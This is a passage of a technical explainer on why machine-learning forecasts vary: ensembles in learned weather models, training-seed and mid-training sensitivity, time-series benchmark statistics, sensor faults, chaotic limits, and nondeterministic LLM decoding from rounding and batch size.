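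This fault barely affects ordinary forecast scores. In these models, a wave's energy is roughly proportional to the cube of its wavelength, so a 400-kilometre wave carries about a thousandth of the energy of a 4,000-kilometre one. Noise of the right size can also score well where the real details are unpredictable. The fault matters more to someone who uses the individual members to study how storms or fronts develop.

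### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Training the same network several times from different random initial weights is another source of spread. The networks tend to agree where the training data constrain the forecast well and to differ elsewhere. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, trained 34 networks of 1.1 billion weights each and used 29 of them, because adding more did not noticeably increase the spread at day five.

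They also perturbed the starting states with bred vectors, which are patterns that the network has amplified. The program adds random noise to the 500-hectopascal height of an earlier state, runs the network six hours ahead with and without the noise, and takes the difference between the two forecasts. It shrinks this difference to a set size, adds it to the next state and repeats the process. After three rounds, the fastest-growing patterns dominate. Each network then runs once with the final pattern added to the starting state and once with it subtracted, so 29 networks give 58 members.

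Mahesh and colleagues tested each source of spread on its own. An ensemble of 29 networks had too little spread in the first days because all its members started from the same state. One network with 29 bred vectors had too little spread at three to five days, when errors in the network itself become important. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, but the ensemble still had too little spread early on for most variables.

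These results don't measure how much of the real uncertainty comes from each source. The researchers tuned the size of the bred vectors on forecasts for 2018 to make the ensemble's spread match its error, so the perturbations may partly make up for uncertainty from sources other than the starting state. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) describes Pangu-Bayes, a model with separate random components for the starting state and the network, so researchers can compare the two on the same cyclones.

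The main advantage of the 29 networks is that they take little computing power, so Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, could run 7,424 members for every day of summer 2023. An event with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in about seven of those members, while an ensemble of 50 would usually miss it. For most variables, however, the 58-member ensemble's errors reached a given size 12 to 18 hours sooner than those of ECMWF's ensemble. Adding members reduces the sampling error but can't correct a mistake that all 29 networks learned from the same data.

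Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN) produce spread by using several separately trained networks and adding noise inside each one. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks, each of which supplies 14 of the 56 ensemble members. Using separate networks represents uncertainty about what the model should have learned, while the noise represents uncertainty that remains because the analyses leave out part of the weather.

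At each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers for each ensemble member and uses them to adjust the network's internal calculations in the same way across the globe. These 32 numbers produce all the variation in an output of 87 million values, so the network can't vary each place independently. This probably explains why FGN captures relationships between places even though its training score evaluates each place separately. The restriction may also be too tight, because some forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh.

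FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average. A smaller version with one network also beat GenCast on almost every measure, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on having four networks.

### Calibration results

The table compares the ratio of spread to error in these tests.

| Ensemble | What differs between members | Test year | Ratio of spread to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast without random sampling | Starting state | 2019 | Well below 1 |
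| GenCast | Noise | 2019 | Very close to 1, usually just below |
| 29 networks | Network | 2018 | Too low in the first days |
| One network with bred vectors | Starting state | 2018 | Too low at 3 to 5 days |
| 29 networks with bred vectors | Network and starting state | 2020 | Too low early for most variables, later near 1 |
| FGN | Network and noise | 2023 | Close to 1 at all lead times |
| Operational GenCast | Noise | 2023 | Good, but slightly worse than FGN for the first 5 to 7 days |

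The best learned ensembles are now about as well calibrated as ECMWF's physics-based one, which also had ratios near 1 in the 2019 comparison. Price and colleagues found GenCast more useful than ECMWF's ensemble for decisions about extreme heat and wind up to a week ahead, in cases where either forecast beat relying on past climate.

Small differences between rows mean little, because the test years and the analyses used as the truth differed. The ratios for the first day or two can also mislead, because an analysis has errors of its own. An ensemble whose spread matches its distance from the analysis may still have too little spread to cover the real weather.

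Good average calibration also requires every network in the ensemble to work. While testing FGN on 2022 data, Alet and colleagues found that one training seed had produced a network whose forecasts were sometimes unstable. They noticed the fault in the average energy at each wavelength and retrained the network with another seed. If they had missed it, up to a quarter of the members in any forecast could have been unreliable.

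## What a different training seed or a faulty input does to a time-series forecast

A time-series model predicts later values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from earlier ones. If the model is a neural network, retraining it with a different seed can change its forecast, and so can wrong readings from a sensor.

### How a seed leads to a different model

Training changes a network's weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples. The error usually has many low points, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches.

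A toy network with a single weight w forecasts tomorrow's demand as w²x + wz, where x is today's demand and z is 1 if tomorrow is a public holiday and 0 otherwise. If the training data contain no holidays and each day's demand equals that of the day before, the training error is proportional to (w² − 1)², which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. Training ends at 1 if it starts at 0.1 and at −1 if it starts at −0.1. Both versions forecast ordinary days perfectly, but for the first holiday one forecasts demand one unit above the previous day's and the other one unit below.

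Real networks have far more weights, and their training data leave many such questions open. Researchers don't agree on which random choice matters most. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the starting weights affected performance more than the order of the batches, and another that found the opposite. It also cites work in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different trained network.

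### Small changes in the middle of training

A difference can also enter after training has begun. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a small language model with 77 million weights partway through training, added a perturbation of nominal size 0.00001 to the copy's weights, and trained both versions on the same batches in the same order.

When the perturbation came at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed 200 steps later about the most likely next piece of text in 35.7% of cases. They also gave different answers to 16.2% of multiple-choice questions, though their average error on new text was nearly the same. After 1,000 steps, they still disagreed about the next piece of text in about 27% of cases, compared with only 1–1.5% when the perturbation came at step 4,000.

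The average error doesn't reveal this because many of the changed predictions were between words with nearly equal probabilities. If one version gives two candidate words probabilities of 31% and 30%, and the other gives them 30% and 31%, the preferred word changes but the error hardly does. Changed answers to test questions can also leave the score the same, if there are as many new mistakes as new correct answers.

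The training program also stores running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which help set the size and direction of the next step. Perturbing these averages had about as large an effect as perturbing the weights. So an engineer who saves only the weights can't expect to resume a run exactly where it stopped.

Reordering the batches separated the runs more than perturbing the weights did. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the two runs' weight updates at a given step, divided by the length of one of the updates. It averaged about 0.5 with perturbed weights and 1.43 with reordered batches. Two unrelated updates of equal length would be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the runs with reordered batches were taking essentially unrelated steps.

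These results don't establish that training is chaotic. Weight perturbations that differed a hundredfold in size led to similar separations, which looks like saturation, but the score used to find sensitive moments doesn't estimate a Lyapunov exponent. Over ten checkpoints, that score also had a correlation of only 0.64 with the final separation, compared with 0.98 for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The sensitive moments may therefore largely be those at which training takes big steps. In a larger model with about 1.5 billion weights, only 2.3% of the preferred predictions changed.

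Damping the training steps at selected moments cut the disagreement in the small model from 35.7% to 0.83%. It also raised the average error on new text by 0.11, which means the model gave the correct next piece of text about 10% less probability. Choosing the moments by gradient size cut the disagreement by about as much, to 0.76%, but fewer of the generated texts stayed identical.

### How much two equally good models disagree

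Comparing models by average error alone can hide how much they disagree. Two yes-or-no models that are each wrong on 10% of cases may disagree on none of the cases or on as many as 20%. Machine-learning researchers call this rate of disagreement churn. Banerjee and colleagues argue that churn leaves out a lot because it measures only differences in final decisions, so they also compare the distributions of the underlying numerical outputs.

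For numerical forecasts, the disagreement follows from how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose two models have errors e₁ and e₂ that average zero, each with variance s², and that the correlation between the errors is r. The true value cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other, so the expected squared disagreement is

E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

With s² = 0.4 and r = 0.9, the mean squared difference between the two models' forecasts is 0.08. The typical disagreement is the square root of that, 0.28, while the typical error is 0.63. Two models with identical scores and highly correlated errors can therefore differ by almost half their typical error.

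Averaging the forecasts of M such models removes part of the error. The variance of the average error contains M terms of s² and M(M − 1) terms of rs², all divided by M², which gives

s²(r + (1 − r)/M).

Averaging the forecasts of five models with the same s² and r gives an error of 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.02) = 0.368, which is 8% lower than a single model's error of 0.4. Averaging an unlimited number of models could only reduce the error to 0.36, because retraining with different seeds doesn't remove mistakes that every model learns from the same data.

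The gain of 0.032 also equals half the squared disagreement (0.04) multiplied by (M − 1)/M, so someone with five forecasts can estimate how much averaging will help before the true value is known. But the disagreement doesn't measure the error that the models share. In this example, the standard deviation among the five models is about 0.2, while the typical error of their average is 0.61, so using the spread as the uncertainty would understate the uncertainty by a factor of three. Weather ensembles that rely only on separately trained networks can have too little spread for the same reason.

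### When the seed matters more than the improvement

Papers that introduce a new forecasting model often claim to reduce error by a few per cent. Whether that is convincing depends on how much the error changes when the same model is trained again.

EntroPE is a network that splits each time series into segments at points where the next value is hard to predict. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025) trained it with five seeds on each of five datasets. One of the datasets, ETTh1, contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard deviation across the seeds.

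| Dataset | 96 steps ahead | 336 steps ahead | 720 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 0.460 ± 0.004 | 0.468 ± 0.013 |
| ETTh2 | 0.333 ± 0.005 | 0.405 ± 0.004 | 0.442 ± 0.012 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 ± 0.006 | 0.413 ± 0.007 | 0.473 ± 0.006 |
| ETTm2 | 0.189 ± 0.003 | 0.336 ± 0.007 | 0.432 ± 0.010 |
| Weather | 0.172 ± 0.001 | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.001 |

At the longest horizon on ETTh1, 30 days, the standard deviation across seeds is 2.8% of the error. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, so reporting only that seed would make the error appear 3% lower, at about 0.453 instead of 0.468, with no change to the model. Abeywickrama and colleagues reported EntroPE's best seeds in an earlier comparison, which they reproduce in an appendix. In their main comparison, which uses averages over three seeds,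 EntroPE's error is 3.2% lower than that of PatchTST, a widely used earlier model.

They also retrained four rival models with three seeds each. The next table compares EntroPE with the best of the four on six datasets, using error averaged over four horizons. The standard error in the last column is calculated from the reported standard deviations.

| Dataset | EntroPE | Best of the four rivals | EntroPE's lead | Standard error of the lead |
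|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| ETTh2 | 0.369 | 0.375 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| ETTm2 | 0.285 | 0.283 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Weather | 0.247 | 0.256 | 0.009 | under 0.001 |
| Solar | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With three seeds per model, a lead must be nearly three standard errors before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The leads on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather are that large, but the differences on ETTh2, ETTm2 and Solar are too small to show which model is better. Averaging over horizons also makes the models look steadier than they are for a user who needs only the 30-day forecast. On ETTh1, the standard deviation of the average was 0.004, less than a third of the standard deviation at the longest horizon.

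The experiment that removed parts of EntroPE to test which ones help gives weaker evidence, because it used a single seed. On ETTm1 at 336 steps, the full model had an error of 0.393, against 0.401 for a version with the finest fixed segments. If both have the seed variation in the first table, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.010, and the gap of 0.008 is no evidence that the flexible segments helped in that case. Some other gaps in the experiment were larger, such as 0.021 on ETTh1 at 720 steps.

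The number of seeds needed follows from a standard formula. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when the standard deviation across seeds is σ, each model needs about

n = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

training runs. For σ = 0.013 and Δ = 0.010, this gives 36 runs per model. With σ = 0.004, as for the average over horizons, four are enough.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used this formula in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, after spending weeks comparing datasets and methods for training language models to reason in Greek. When they trained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had measured. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, which was more than their budget allowed.

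Two of their three scores are almost equal and the third is far lower, so changing the seed may cause occasional failures rather than a similar amount of variation in every run. The one unstable network in the FGN tests may be a similar case. If such failures are common, a formula based on a bell curve is only a rough guide, and a handful of runs can easily include none of them.

### A comparison with almost no seed effect

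*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) found the opposite in finance. The choice of network design accounted for 99.90% of the variance in error, and the seed for at most 0.04%. The study compared nine designs on hourly prices of cryptocurrencies, currencies and stock indices. It used 648 runs to train each design with three seeds on 12 assets, for forecasts 4 and 24 hours ahead, and another 270 to tune the settings.

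The 99.90% share due to design partly reflects which designs were compared. Including a very poor design increases the variance between designs without changing the effect of the seed. When Saidd left out LSTM, an older type of network, and put the errors for different assets and horizons on a common scale, the share due to design fell to 68.33%. The seed's share was still tiny, so the ranking of designs in this experiment probably doesn't depend on which seeds were used.

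But networks trained with different seeds can make different forecasts even when their average error is stable. The models predicted the direction of price changes correctly 50.08% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Suppose actual price changes are unpredictable and have a variance of 1, while each network's forecasts have a variance of 0.01 and are unrelated to those of the other networks. Every network then has an error variance of 1.01, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.99. Their average squared errors are almost identical, yet any two networks agree on the direction only half the time, so a trader who acts on the predicted direction would often trade differently with a different seed.

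### Faulty sensors

A forecasting model can also receive wrong readings while the process it predicts continues normally. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) corrupted the models' input histories but left the values to be predicted unchanged. They used four datasets: air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, ETTh1, and road traffic near San Francisco. From 96 hours of history, each model predicted one quantity over the next six hours for the pollution and wind turbine datasets, and every channel over the next 96 hours for ETTh1 and the traffic dataset.

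They tested eight faults, one at a time:

| Fault | Effect on the readings | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Readings shift away from the true value | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Variations become smaller | A quarter of their true size |
| Noise | Each reading gets a random error | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading per affected channel jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
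| Time stretch | Half of the record runs too slowly | Factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Half of the record runs too fast, then repeats its last value | Factor of 10 |
| Stuck sensor | Readings freeze at one value | The whole record |
| Missing data | All channels drop out together | Half of the record |

For each test case, the program drew a severity at random between zero and the strongest setting. For every fault except missing data, greater severity also meant more affected channels, up to half of those eligible. The main measure is the mean squared error with a fault divided by the error without one. Each model's score is its ratio under the fault that harms it most.

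The simplest forecast for the wind turbine repeats the last reading, and its error rose from 0.389 to 0.514 (32%). An increase of this size would result if the harmful fault was noise. At severity s, noise affects the power sensor with probability s/2 and then adds s² to the squared error, so the expected increase is s³/2. Averaged over all severities from 0 to 1, this is 1/8, and 0.389 + 0.125 = 0.514. A model that combines many readings could do better by averaging out some of the noise, or worse by relying heavily on faulty sensors.

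The model that forecast best with clean data was often not the best with faulty data. In the traffic tests, PatchTST had the lowest error on clean data, at 0.453, against 0.575 for ModernTCN, a convolutional network. But ModernTCN had the lower error when each model was tested with the fault that harmed it most. Unless faults made ModernTCN more accurate, PatchTST's error must have risen by more than 26%. For the wind turbine, ModernTCN and the linear model DLinear were slightly more accurate on clean data, but GRU, a recurrent network, had the lowest error under faults. In Beijing, GRU was best with both clean and faulty data.

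A model with a low ratio can still be a poor choice. If a fault adds 0.1 to the squared error of two models, the one with a clean error of 0.2 gets a ratio of 1.5, while the one with a clean error of 1.0 gets 1.1 despite being far less accurate. On ETTh1, GRU had the lowest ratio but also the highest clean error among the trained models. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error and the error under faults alongside the ratio.

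Noise and other wrong values did the most damage in the two single-target tasks, whereas frozen or missing readings did the most damage on ETTh1 and in traffic. The number of targets seems to explain part of this difference. When the researchers had the models forecast only the oil temperature from the ETTh1 data, wrong values became the most harmful fault type for all seven models at 96 hours.

Repeating the training with two more seeds did not change which models scored best, although the order of the others sometimes changed. The ratio varied by no more than 0.118 between seeds in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The main differences in robustness are therefore unlikely to come from chance differences between training runs.

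None of the seven protective methods tested worked everywhere. Adversarial training, which uses gradients to find harmful changes to the input and trains the network on them, made models less sensitive to faults in the two single-target tasks but more sensitive on the traffic data. Rescaling each input by its own mean and variance lowered the error on clean inputs for ETTh1 and traffic, but made the models more sensitive to faults on every dataset and with every seed. Averaging several models' forecasts reduced the error most consistently, but only slightly. On ETTh1 it lowered the error on clean inputs by 0.005, or about 1%. If the averaged models were equally accurate, a reduction this small implies that the correlation between their errors was at least 0.98.

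The tests used artificial faults, one at a time, with strengths chosen to make datasets comparable rather than to match how often sensors fail in practice. The benchmark can expose a fragile model, but an operator would still have to test the remaining candidates on faults recorded at their own plant.

### How far ahead a chaotic series can be forecast

In a chaotic system, even perfect sensors and a well-trained network leave a small error that grows. To compare systems that change at different speeds, researchers measure forecasts in units of 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. The valid prediction time is

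VPT = λT,

where T is the first moment at which the forecast error, divided by the typical variation of the series, exceeds a chosen threshold ε. If the error starts at e₀ and grows exponentially, the earlier formula for the prediction time gives VPT = ln(ε/e₀).

With a starting error of 1% and a threshold of 40%, the valid prediction time is ln 40 ≈ 3.7 Lyapunov times. That is 4.1 time units for Lorenz's three-variable system, where λ is about 0.91, and 5.3 days for a system whose errors double every day. Because the result depends on the threshold, two studies are comparable only if they use the same one.

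A network also adds a new error b at each step of a rollout. If every step multiplies existing errors by a, the total after n steps is b(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = b(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1). With b = 0.001 and a = 1.1, the error reaches 0.4 after 39 steps. Halving b delays this to about 46 steps, and lowering a to 1.05 instead delays it to about 62.

*A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) measured both quantities in five types of network trained to predict a double pendulum, a one-dimensional equation with irregular waves, and a two-dimensional turbulent flow. The networks had about the same number of weights and were trained only to predict a single step ahead. The training and test data for the double pendulum were 2,000 ten-second simulations from random starting positions.

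Two of the networks predict the state's rate of change and use it to update the current state, as a numerical solver does. The other three predict the next state directly. The two solver-like networks added less error per step, amplified perturbations less and gave more accurate long forecasts. One likely reason is that they only have to learn the change. With a step of 0.05 seconds, an error of 0.02 in the rate of change becomes an error of 0.001 in the state.

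Lower error amplification is an advantage only until it matches the rate of the real system. A network that amplifies errors more slowly than that is less sensitive to small changes than the system is, like the learned weather models that lack the butterfly effect. A stable rollout therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the right dynamics. Biswas also compared the forecasts' long-run statistics with those of the true systems.

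Uncertainty about the starting state can also limit a forecast, because the observations may fit more than one state. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2026) uses a system that doubles a number v at each step and keeps only the fractional part, with a little noise. The observer sees only cos(2πv), also with noise. The values 0.1 and 0.9 give the same reading, and so do the values that follow them, 0.2 and 0.8, so without noise the observer could never tell which starting value was correct. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which would give a reading near −1 instead of 0.81.

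Two otherwise identical networks were trained to estimate the state from these readings. The network trained on a score similar to the CRPS found both groups of possible states, but the one trained on the error of the mean did not. Established statistical methods also failed, even with up to 3,000 ensemble members, whereas the successful network needed only ten.

### Long-run statistics after the forecast has failed

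A forecast of a chaotic system can still behave realistically after it stops matching the system's actual path, but the usual error scores penalise this. If a series has variance s², always forecasting its long-run mean gives an average squared error of s². A realistic forecast that is no longer related to the true series gives 2s², as the disagreement formula does for r = 0. Squared error therefore ranks a flat line above a realistic trajectory in long forecasts, so long-run behaviour needs separate measures, such as the distribution of values.

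*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) tested general-purpose time-series models, which train on many kinds of series and then forecast a new one without further training. Across 135 simulated chaotic systems, these models were competitive with networks trained specifically for each system, particularly when training data were scarce. After their point forecasts had failed, the general-purpose models still preserved the geometry and statistics of the systems' long-run behaviour.

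One mechanism behind this is what Zhang and Gilpin call context parroting, in which the models find an earlier stretch of the input that resembles the latest values and copy what came next. The copied values come from the real system, so they have realistic statistics even when they are the wrong continuation. A model can therefore pass a test of long-run behaviour without having learned the system's equations.

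Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained their model Panda entirely on simulations of about 20,000 chaotic systems that an evolutionary search had produced. Panda could forecast chaotic systems that were not in its training data, including some whose states vary across space, although its training systems had only a few variables each.

General-purpose models do less well on some ordinary series. In the sensor-fault benchmark, the general-purpose model Chronos-2 did no better on the Beijing air data than repeating the last reading, and it did worse than that on the wind turbine data. It was also the model most sensitive to faults on the ETTh1 and traffic data. Windmann and colleagues cite a study by Toner and colleagues in which general-purpose models did worse on cloud-computing data than repeating an earlier period of the series.

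Copying is also more promising for small systems than for large ones. A system with three variables soon returns close to an earlier state, so a fairly short record contains useful matches. For the whole atmosphere, the record would have to cover 10³⁰ years, by van den Dool's estimate. Success on simple chaotic systems is therefore weak evidence that the same models could forecast the weather.

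## How a language model given the same prompt writes different texts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding program uses the scores to pick one. The program adds that token to the input, and the model computes new scores. Two runs from the same prompt may pick different tokens at any step, and after that, each run continues a different text.

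### From scores to a token

The decoding program first turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are plausible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%, so programs treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to pick the highest score every time. This is greedy decoding.

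At higher temperatures the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.665 gives the first token, one between 0.665 and 0.910 the second, and anything higher the third. Two runs with different sampling seeds pick the same token with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51. They agree on ten such choices in a row about 0.1% of the time.

Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it can trap a model in a loop that repeats the same phrase. To leave the loop, the program has to draw a less likely token. At low temperatures T, the chance of that falls roughly as exp(−g/T), where g is the gap in score between the repeated token and its best competitor. With g = 5, the chance is 0.7% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.5. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) confirmed this pattern in twelve loops of the small model GPT-2, and also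 found that a small reasoning model did best on school maths problems at T = 0.6. At lower temperatures, the reasoning model kept reworking the same step until it reached its token limit.

### Sums that depend on their order

Even with greedy decoding, a language model often gives different texts for the same prompt, because the hardware rounds the long sums that produce each token's score. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds numbers between 1 and 2 to multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078.

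In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders, using the 16-bit format BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps of about 0.0000001 in this range, both orders give the same result.

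Yuan and colleagues explain the changing order by the timing of parallel threads on a GPU. Selz and Craig suspected a similar run-to-run effect in some learned weather models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives a different explanation. The researchers ran one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers each time. They write that calculating a language model's scores normally involves no sum whose order depends on which thread finishes first.

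In their account, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes requests that arrive close together as one batch. In a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and combines their partial results. One core that adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in that order gets 1, but if one core holds the 1 while another adds the two small numbers, the combined result is 1.0078.

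A server would give the same output again for exactly the same set of requests, but users can't see how many other people are using it, so changes in its output look random to them. This also happens on servers that run on CPUs.

How a server divides up a single request can also affect the output. Suppose it processes tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks to process 128 tokens at once. If it has already stored results for 80 of them and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, so it groups the numbers differently.

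Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is more convincing because, in its tests, all differences between texts disappeared once the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are valid whichever explanation is right, since the team varied the batch size and hardware on purpose.

### One changed token

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program picked "have".

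The gap between two words' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the word.

Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new word. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the differences between the texts arose later. The most frequent text appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random matched in less than 8% of cases.

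Two runs are more likely to diverge when the text is longer. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking different tokens at each step, they have a 37% chance of writing the same 1,000 tokens but a 0.005% chance of writing the same 10,000. Runs of reasoning models are especially likely to diverge because these models write long intermediate steps before they answer. In an AI agent, the token that differs may be part of a command, so the two runs can also receive different results from their tools.

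### The effect on test scores

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights. They ran the models with greedy decoding on every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, which made 12 set-ups. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, on two maths tests, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

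| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, corresponds to fewer than three problems, but it is still surprisingly high. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which is the maximum under independence. Real tests also contain problems that a model nearly always or almost never solves, which lowers the standard deviation. Chance may have inflated the figure, because a standard deviation estimated from only 12 set-ups has a standard error of about a fifth of its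 value. Some set-ups may also have changed several answers in the same direction.

On MATH500 the same model's accuracy looks stable, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its texts differed between set-ups in BF16. Many of its answers may have changed too. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and its results on the other 400 never changed, the standard deviation would be about the same, at √(100 × 0.25)/500, or 1.0 points.

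Text length varied even more. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the length averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem for this reasoning model, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher who claims to have shortened a model's reasoning therefore has to rule out a change of batch size or GPU as the cause.

Numerical noise matters much less when researchers average over many sampled runs. At T = 0.7 with 16 runs per AIME'24 problem, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's average accuracy across six set-ups was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.7. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but random sampling alone could explain it. If the model solved half of the problems 85% of the time and the other half 15%, sampling would produce standard deviations of 1.6 points with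 16 runs and 0.8 with 64. Their advice to average over several sampled runs and report error bars, or to use FP32 for a single greedy run, is sound either way.

### Making the text repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the program adds the numbers in each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. When a calculation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, the program always splits them into blocks of 256, 256, 256 and 232. The usual method splits them into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on how much other work the chip has. With the fixed order, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

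The remedy slows down text generation. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 42 seconds (62% longer) with the best version of the new calculations. Much of the slowdown came from software that was not yet optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation of batch effects and describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, builds on this work.

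A fixed order guarantees identical text only on the same hardware and software. Yuan and colleagues tried to make results agree across machines too. When they ran everything in FP32, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 texts differed between set-ups, but FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It kept differing texts below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

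*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction with less overhead for texts generated at different numerical precisions. On one type of GPU, with batches of up to four requests, it adds less than 4% to the response time. It makes the texts agree more often but doesn't guarantee identical texts.

Repeatable arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on texts it has generated. Many such methods assume that the training program gives these texts the same probabilities as the program that generated them. Rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly, and in one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab the training collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two programs' results were identical down to the last bit. It also ran smoothly with a statistical correction for the difference.

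None of these remedies makes an answer more likely to be right. If a server always returns the same one of the 80 texts about Feynman, its users no longer see how close the model came to writing one of the others. Users can better judge how much to trust an answer by sampling several runs than by reading a single fixed text.

### Small changes to the prompt

An extra space or a synonym in the prompt changes the tokens the model receives. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and all later scores depend on these numbers. The change can therefore alter which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, just as a rounding difference can.

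Rewording a prompt can shift the scores much more than rounding does. Suppose two tokens have scores of 20.0 and 19.6. A single rounding step of 0.125 can't reverse their order, but a rewording that lowers the first score by 0.5 can. Edits to the prompt can therefore change the text at steps where rounding wouldn't, sometimes at the first token. Greedy decoding and a fixed order of sums don't prevent this, because the input is different.

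Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym may change the meaning a little, which can justify a different answer. To study sensitivity separately from meaning, researchers can change the embeddings directly, by an amount too small to turn one word into another. They can also control the size of this change, which is hard to do with words.

### Whether text generation is chaotic

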